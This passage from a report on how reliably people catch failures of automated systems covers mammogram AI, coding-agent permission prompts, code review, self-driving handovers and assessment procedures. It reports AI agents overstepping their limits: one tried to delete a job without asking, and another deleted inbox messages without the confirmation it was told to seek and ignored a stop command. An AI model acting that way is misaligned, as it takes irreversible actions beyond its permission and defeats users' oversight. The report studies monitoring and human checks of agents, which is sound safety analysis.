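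Chen's experiment suggests that AI and human readers also tend to raise false alarms on the same mammograms. Readers working without the AI correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. In ordinary screening, a radiologist clears about 98% of healthy women. The researchers chose the test cases, and people in such tests call back more women than they would at work, so we can't infer much about everyday screening from the size of the gap.

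For ordinary photographs the picture was different, at least at first. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured what they called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong on the same image. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than independent errors would, and a κ of 1 means they coincide completely. For the Norwegian cancers, κ is 0.56. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks made very similar errors to each other, but that their errors overlapped with people's only a little more than expected by chance.

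The overlap between human and model errors may grow as models improve. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021), a follow-up study, found that models still made different errors from people, but that training on far more images often made their errors more like people's. A person backing up a more accurate model could therefore have fewer failures to catch but a smaller chance of catching each one.

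Researchers have more often compared language models with each other than with people. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the mistakes of more capable models were becoming more alike. This matters to a company that replaces the human fallback with a second model, but an assessor cannot use it to work out how often a person would miss the same errors. A figure from photographs or mammograms cannot replace a measurement on the task in question.

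### A proposal to score the person and the AI together

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that developers should judge an AI system by how much safer it makes the people who use it. The paper criticizes the conclusions drawn from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify laboratory hazards. The test's creators concluded that current models were unsafe to rely on, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that an AI which spots 70% of hazards is still useful as a second check on a tired researcher, since an accident requires both to miss the same hazard.

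Here the AI backs up the person, which reverses the usual roles, but the calculation is the same. Radpour projects, for three scenarios, the share of hazards that both the person and the AI would miss. The last column shows the range of possible shares given only their two miss rates.

| Scenario | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss, according to Radpour | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
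| Ordinary person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 0 to 20% |
| Ordinary person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0 to 20% |
| Tired person, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0 to 30% |

Each projection multiplies the person's miss rate by the AI's, which assumes that their misses are independent. Radpour did not test this assumption. If their misses overlapped completely, the tired person would still benefit, because the AI misses fewer hazards than they do, but there would be no benefit in the other two scenarios.

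Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and calls for future tests to measure them, but also claims that an AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses when the AI only advises. In Chen's study the AI only advised, and readers missed twice as many of the cancers that it failed to mark. If a person in the second scenario missed 61% of the hazards that the AI overlooked, both would miss 0.3 × 0.61 = 18%, and the gain would shrink from 14 points to less than 2. Laboratory hazards differ from mammograms, so this calculation only illustrates how much the gain depends on the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated.

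The projections also assume that people act on every correct warning. In the second scenario, the hazards that the person misses and the AI catches make up 14% of all hazards. If the person dismisses one in five of those warnings, another 2.8% of all hazards get through.

Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a real benefit, but more than half of the errors remained, and the reduction does not show that people's errors were independent of the AI's. Radpour also cites a large meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), but its results are less encouraging than Radpour suggests. Across 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

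The proposal to test the AI and its user together is sound, because a single accuracy threshold for the AI cannot show whether a laboratory is safer with it. The test should give real users the same hazards with and without the AI, and count how many go uncaught in each case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Many AI systems of this kind will fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

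These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which the overseer must catch errors, or require anyone to measure that rate on the cases where the system fails. A provider could meet the design requirements whether overseers miss one error in ten or six in ten, so compliance does not give an assessor a number to use in a safety argument. Even when two people separately confirm a face match, they may make the same mistake because both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

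## Counting on people to answer or stop AI agents

With deferral, a person decides one case at a time. An AI agent works through many steps with software tools, such as searching files, running commands or sending emails, and may need a person at any step. The person may have to answer the agent's question, approve an action before the agent carries it out, or notice unprompted that the work has gone wrong.

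| Demand on the person | What the person knows | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | What the agent is unsure about, but perhaps little of what it has done so far | Usually unlimited, because the agent waits |
| Approve an action | The proposed action, often written as a technical command | Usually unlimited, but a session can bring dozens of requests |
| Notice a fault unprompted | Whatever the person chooses to look at | Until the agent does something irreversible or someone relies on the result |

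Each demand needs its own failure probability. Most of the usage data is about coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

### Answering the agent's questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares half a million Claude Code sessions by task complexity. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

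The questions therefore come disproportionately from hard tasks, much like the cases a classifier defers. But Anthropic did not measure how often users answered correctly, so the data provide no failure rate. The company also warned that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

These figures come from customers' private sessions, so outsiders can't repeat the count. They can roughly check a related figure, the average number of agent actions per user prompt, against *SWE-chat* (2026), an academic collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share. It contains about 2 million agent actions and 229,000 user prompts, or about nine actions per prompt, while Anthropic's average is about ten. This average doesn't measure whether the questions came at the right time.

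The average of ten comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A question about execution may therefore concern details the user had left to the agent and never looked at.

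Expertise seems to help when a session runs into trouble. Expert users' troubled sessions ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. However, an AI model rated the users' expertise, partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

Sometimes the agent should ask but doesn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without asking the user, who could probably have named the right one in seconds.

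### Approving actions one at a time

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless. An assessor needs to know how often people approve harmful actions.

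Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command when an AI agent asked for permission. In each session, one permission request showed such a command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. Both let through the remaining 110.

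| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 95% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 86% of all the dangerous commands. This measures how much a person and an automated safeguard struggle with the same commands, although the evidence would be weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes that the failures are independent, would predict about 100 joint failures, slightly fewer than the actual 110. People who miss 86% of dangerous commands cannot do much worse on the ones the check misses, so the independence assumption matters less here than their high overall failure rate.

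Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repeated approval probably makes people less attentive. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may partly reflect that testers who clicked through fastest were more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

Anthropic used the experiment to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a bad command had run. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

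People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time.

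The plain-language descriptions probably helped. Participants also saw unwanted actions often, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants may have approved some actions deliberately, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

Yan let another 35 people set rules in advance for whole categories of action. They wanted to keep the decision and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This gave them little protection, because they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

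A person can't refuse an action they are never asked to approve. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests bypassed. If human approval is counted as a safety barrier, those sessions count as failures of that barrier, however carefully people review requests in the rest.

### Noticing a fault without a prompt

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and rely more on stepping in when they notice trouble. Anthropic found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.

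Anthropic interpreted the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same data under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Neither interpretation gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the turns in which a user should have interrupted but didn't.

People may supervise AI agents least on the hardest tasks. In Anthropic's data on agents that its customers build, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones.

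Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people miss faults. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The table shows the results for the 71 usable cases.

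| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general extra checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the earlier formula for silent failures, D (not noticing) is 39 out of 71 here, or 55%, and F (noticing but responding badly) is 4 out of the remaining 32, or 12.5%. Together they give a failure rate of 61%, nearly all from not noticing. Most people looked for problems, but in the wrong places.

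In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave little warning of a missed defect. Knowing the subject appeared to matter more than familiarity with the tool. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

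The 61% also depends on which defects were chosen, because participants fixed 75% of them in one task and only 8% in another. An assessor would have to weight these rates by how often an agent makes each kind of error, as with the takeover scenarios for drivers.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treated the result as suggestive.

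*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that people missed small errors with large effects when they read a detailed record of the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

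The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests grew, human reviewers commented on more of them than before, but the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

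The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they did not claim that review still caught the errors. The merge rate can't show whether it did, because the rate would also be high if reviewers approved everything.

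The revert rate has a different weakness: it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Here are invented figures for 1,000 changes under careful and hasty review.

| | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a fault | 100 | 100 |
| Faults caught in review | 60 | 20 |
| Faults that reach the shared code | 40 | 80 |
| Faults found later and reverted | 20 | 20 |
| Faults still in the code | 20 | 60 |

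The number of reverts is the same, but hasty review leaves three times as many faults in the code. Developers would plausibly find a smaller share of the faults later if fewer developers had read the code.

Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI-written code. They found, however, that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

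Other projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Human review still decreased overall as signs of automation increased.

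*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and that agents' changes were becoming less likely to go unreviewed. Projects that skipped some reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This looks more like a deliberate choice based on risk than neglect. But both studies count reviews, which doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

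### How far the comparison with vehicles holds

An AI agent can usually wait for a person to answer its question, whereas a car travelling at 110 km/h can't wait for its driver to respond. The agent is more like a stationary robotaxi that has requested remote assistance, with the same risk of a backlog when too many requests reach the same staff.

People may not use the extra time. Yan's participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each action, although the assistant would have waited longer. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants decided when to hand in their code. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect, so it doesn't prove that more time would have helped.

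In a silent failure, the agent does not wait at all. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists continuing after an attempted interruption as a distinct kind of failure. Anyone who claims that a person can stop an agent should therefore test the stop command as well as the person.

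Software offers more chances to recover than driving does, because a reviewer who misses a fault may be able to undo it a week later, while a driver can't undo a collision. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public service were irreversible. However, the estimate relies on a model's judgement of individual actions, and several reversible actions can add up to irreversible harm.

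Almost any driver knows enough to recognise a stationary car as a hazard, but a person can look at an agent's faulty output and lack the expertise to see what is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone and need to supervise while the agent works. That makes sense for an action such as deleting a file, which may leave no trace in the final output. But supervising the agent as it worked would not obviously have helped Dissanayake's participants, who could have found every defect by inspecting or testing the code.

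The evidence on dependence is uneven. He and colleagues measured the load on shared reviewers, but not how many more errors the reviewers missed because of it. Anthropic measured a decline in refusals over a session, but the claim that people lose skill over months of using agents rests on argument and personal accounts. One user, for example, described their own coding skills to Dissanayake and colleagues as "getting rusty". A person and an agent can also share a misunderstanding if the person asks the agent to check its own work, as some participants did.

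None of these studies measured whether the tasks that are hard for the agent are also hard for the person. Anthropic's table compares people with an automated check, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves. Researchers could test this directly by planting similar faults in tasks the agent usually gets right and in tasks it usually gets wrong, then comparing how many faults reviewers miss in each group.

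## Changing the design so that less rests on the person

If the same situations are hard for both the machine and the person, a design change has to improve those situations. In the earlier worked example, the hard 1% of situations accounted for 360 of the 361 joint failures per million demands. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| Change | Person's average failure rate | Joint failures per million demands |
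|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39% | 361 |
| Halve the person's failures in ordinary situations | 0.90% | 360 |
| Halve the person's failures in hard situations | 1.19% | 181 |
| Halve the machine's failures in hard situations | 1.39% | 181 |
| Halve both in hard situations | 1.19% | 91 |

Halving either the machine's or the person's failures in hard situations cuts the joint failure probability from 0.00036 to about 0.00018. Halving the person's failures in ordinary situations prevents only one joint failure in every two million demands, although it cuts the person's average failure rate by more than a third. A company that judged its training by that average would therefore train people for ordinary situations, even though training for hard ones would prevent far more joint failures.

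### Stopping without the person's help

A design relies least on the person when the machine can reach a safe state by itself. Bainbridge recommended this for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

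A car does this with a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it drives itself to a stop after a failure or when it can't continue the trip. The stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, reduces the risk of a crash but does not remove it. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues rank parking areas as safest, followed by lay-bys and hard shoulders. A stop that blocks a traffic lane is the most dangerous, but it may be the only one available to a car that has lost its cameras or steering.

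An immediate halt can be the right response for a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*. On a motorway, though, the traffic behind may not stop in time. National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles* reports that in England from 2016 to 2020, collisions with stopped vehicles made up 2.99% of all collisions on conventional motorways and 5.26% on motorways without a hard shoulder. These shares do not measure the risk of each stop, and they differ partly because motorways without a hard shoulder have fewer collisions between moving vehicles.

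A quiet motorway may be no safer to stop on than a busy one, because the traffic is faster. The AA's *17 minutes to spot a live lane breakdown on smart motorways* quotes an assumption in an official hazard log that the risk from off-peak stops in a traffic lane is 216% higher, or about three times as high, without a hard shoulder. On these smart motorways, radar detects stopped vehicles and alerts a control room, where an operator investigates and sets the warning signs. An automatic stop there still relies partly on a person to answer an alarm.

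An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the automation has to keep it flying until it lands. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020, can land some small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, but it needs working sensors and a suitable runway within reach. An AI agent can usually stop before an irreversible action, but stopping halfway through a database change could leave the database in a worse state than finishing or undoing the change.

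An automatic stop is another barrier, and it too must be checked for dependence. Suppose the car in the worked example tries to stop itself whenever the person has failed, and that the stop fails 1% of the time in ordinary situations and 30% of the time in hard ones. Its average failure rate over all demands is 1.29%, so multiplying the barriers' average failure rates would give about five accidents per million demands. The true figure is 108, because nearly all the cases that reach the automatic stop are hard.

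The stop can also fail because of the error that made it necessary. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer, but the software could not determine that without detecting where she was.

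Accident reports may not reveal unsafe stops by automated vehicles. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft UN rules for automated driving, pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a completed stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. An assessor should ask for the locations of all stops, including those the manufacturer counts as successful.

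### Google's decision and the state of Level 3 cars

Google's self-driving project first considered using drivers as the fallback. In autumn 2012 it lent automated Lexus cars to employees from other teams for the freeway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew cameras were recording them. Even so, one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reported that others napped or put on makeup.

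The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to develop cars that needed no human intervention, partly for safety and partly to serve people who cannot drive. It did not report how many volunteers stopped paying attention, so there is no failure rate to cite. Still, the volunteers had more reason than most drivers to watch the road, because they had signed a promise and knew they were on camera.

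Redundant equipment took over the driver's role. According to Digital Trends, a Google engineer told reporters that the new car had two steering motors and several ways to stop. Waymo, which grew out of the project, removed the driver but still uses remote staff to help.

Level 3 cars still rely on a driver to take over, and carmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly pulled back from them. Mercedes-Benz started selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022 but left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW offered a system from 2024 to mid-2026, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. S&P Global (2026) attributed the retreat to high costs, weak demand, slow regulation and little benefit for customers.

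BMW's Level 3 system cost about €6,000 and worked only on approved German motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gives an expected price of about €1,450 for the Level 2 replacement, which works at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to watch the road.

BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes part of Level 3's higher price to backup brakes, steering and power, which keep a single fault from causing a loss of control. Most buyers were unwilling to pay for this and chose a Level 2 system, which works at twice the speed but relies on the driver's constant attention. The Level 2 system is not necessarily more dangerous, because its driver should at least be looking at the road when something goes wrong.

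China, by contrast, will require the car to do much more than brake in a straight line if the driver does not take over. In December 2025 it approved two Level 3 models, limited to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Under a mandatory standard that will apply to new models from July 2027, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or at least stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, GlobalAutoRegs reported.

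A UN regulation on automated driving could come sooner. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

General Motors plans an eyes-off system for 2028. Its chief product officer said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy," according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. The test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and power, but reports from 2025 described a system that would still need a person for off-ramps and complicated city streets. An assessor should judge the system by what the car does at an off-ramp if the driver is asleep, rather than by its label.

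Mercedes-Benz plans a new Level 3 version that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, although it has given no date. Drivers could use it more often, but it could also hand control back to them in harder situations than Drive Pilot did. A failure rate measured in slow traffic and good weather would not apply to it.

### Handing over earlier or in stages

If the machine cannot reach a safe state alone, it can still give the person more warning. In a staged handover, the person might first get a notice that trouble is likely, then a request to look at the road, and only then a request to take control. The machine keeps driving throughout, so the person can work out what is happening before they have to act. Grace periods in nuclear plants serve the same purpose but last much longer.

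Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) tested a simple version in *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*. People in a driving simulator used a phone while the car drove itself, and some heard a warning sound well before the takeover request. Those who heard the early warning looked at the road more before the handover and put the phone task aside earlier than those who heard only the request. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many would have avoided a crash.

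The machine can give early notice only of problems it can predict. A map can show the end of the motorway, and a weather report can warn of fog, but neither can predict a burst tyre. More cautious predictions also produce more false alarms. If only one warning in twenty leads to a handover, drivers may reasonably learn to ignore the warnings, so a test in which a handover request follows every warning would overstate the benefit.

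The machine can also check that the person is ready before it gives up control. The new UN rules require this check for systems that depend on a driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from AUTOCRYPT, which sells automotive security products. The check's value depends on what it measures, since the drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track experiments while looking at the object would have passed a check of where they were looking.

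Bainbridge suggested automating some of the actions when there is too much to do in the time available, and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator. A car could slow down and keep a safe distance while the driver decides how to steer round an obstacle. Designers must make this division obvious, or the driver may assume that the car is steering too.

### Information and controls that bypass the failure

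People can compensate for a failed machine only if they can see what is happening and act on it. Bainbridge supported a proposal to wire the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments, and to use the computer for the details. Operators would then still have the essential readings if the computer failed. She also wanted the automation to monitor the process for unusual movements and to make its own failures obvious.

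An independent source of information helps only if it works in the conditions that caused the main source to fail and the crew has practised using it. When blocked probes left the crew of Air France 447 without reliable airspeed, they needed information that didn't come from those probes. Airbus offers a Back-Up Speed Scale, which guides pilots by the angle at which air meets the wing, but its procedure limits its use to altitudes lower than that flight's cruising level.

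Controls need the same independence. A stop command that an AI agent has to read and obey passes through the system that may have failed. Cutting off the agent's access to its tools does not depend on its cooperation, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. An assessor can test this separation by disabling the automation and checking which displays and controls still work.

Extra instruments cost money and take up space, and people may not know which one to believe when two disagree. If operators normally work from the computer's displays, they may be slow to use the backup instruments. A separate wall display deserves little credit until someone has measured how well operators perform with it.

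### Keeping the person in practice

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that briefly returning a task to people improved their later monitoring of the automation. The set-up was similar to that of the 1993 complacency experiment, but some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before the program resumed. Afterwards they caught significantly more of the program's misses than people who had used the automation throughout.

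The result supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, though, and tested whether people noticed faults they already knew how to recognise, so it does not show how often a driver or plant operator must practise to stay competent for years.

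Practice by hand also causes failures. In the worked example, the person fails on 1% of ordinary demands, far more often than the machine. If they handled 1% of the ordinary demands alone for practice, they would fail 99 times in a million demands. If this practice halved their failures in hard situations, it would prevent 180 joint failures, for a net reduction of about 80. Doubling the practice without any further improvement would bring the failures during practice to 198, more than the 180 prevented. Keeping the machine ready to intervene during practice would avoid most of these failures.

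Simulators let people practise hard situations without danger. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was enough for learning the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To learn to recognise faults from changes over time, people need a simulator that reproduces those changes. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses.

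Predictable training can give a false impression of skill. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it usually is in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when it came unexpectedly. Assessors should therefore give little weight to pass rates from tests whose contents people know in advance.

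Practising handovers on an empty, sunny road can teach drivers where the controls are, but it will mostly reduce failures in ordinary situations. Adding false failures to keep people alert is risky. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system if designers deliberately made the computer fail more often.

### Enough remote staff for the worst common cause

The San Francisco power cut showed why a company should size its remote staff for the largest event that could affect many cars at once. In the earlier invented example, enough staff to handle the power cut would be busy only about a quarter of the time on an ordinary day. Staffing at that level is expensive, and people with so little to do may lose practice or stop paying attention.

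The company could instead limit how many cars one event can affect. With the original 70 agents, it could keep response times to about a minute if no more than about 190 cars began requesting help every five minutes. It could also call in trained reserves, but they would have to arrive before the backlog formed.

Cars also need a safe fallback for when remote staff don't answer. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. A car could pull over and park automatically after waiting two minutes for an answer. But a common cause that affects many cars at once can fill the parking spaces as well as the queue for remote staff. García and colleagues note that roadside refuge lanes hold few vehicles, while larger parking areas at interchanges hold more but may be too far away for a damaged car to reach.

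### A procedure for judging a claimed figure

An assessor should decide separately for each trigger whether to credit the person as a barrier, because the same person may deserve credit when a cable breaks on a clear day but not in fog.

1. **Give no credit if the person has no realistic chance to help.** This applies if they depend on a sensor or control that has failed, or if the harm comes before they could respond. It also applies if the safety argument has already counted the same person's action as part of another barrier. For a silent failure, give no credit without evidence that people notice it in time. The evidence for this decision comes from wiring diagrams, staffing plans, measured time budgets and tests with the failed equipment switched off. Set the conditional failure probability to 1.

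2. **Accept the figure if tests and records support it.** The company needs a record of how often each trigger occurs in use, and tests of people who resemble the real users in age, training and recent practice. The machine must fail in the tests as it would at work. The upper end of the 95% confidence range must be below the claimed figure, which takes at least 29 different people for a claim of 0.1 and 299 for 0.01. For remote staff, the tests must include the worst common cause.

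3. **Raise the figure if the person can help but some of this evidence is missing.** If nobody knows the mix of triggers, use the failure rate from the hardest one. If the company has not tested a trigger, assume that the person always fails there. In the earlier takeover example, this would raise the overall failure probability from 15% to 27% if there were no tests in fog. If the tests used easy conditions or unusually alert people, repeat them before using their results.

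After these decisions, the assessor can multiply the machine's failure rate for each trigger by the probability that the person fails when that trigger occurs, and add the results. If the total is too high, the company has to change the design or provide better evidence. A software update, a higher speed limit or a larger fleet can change the triggers or the load on the staff, so the company must recheck the affected figures before relying on them.
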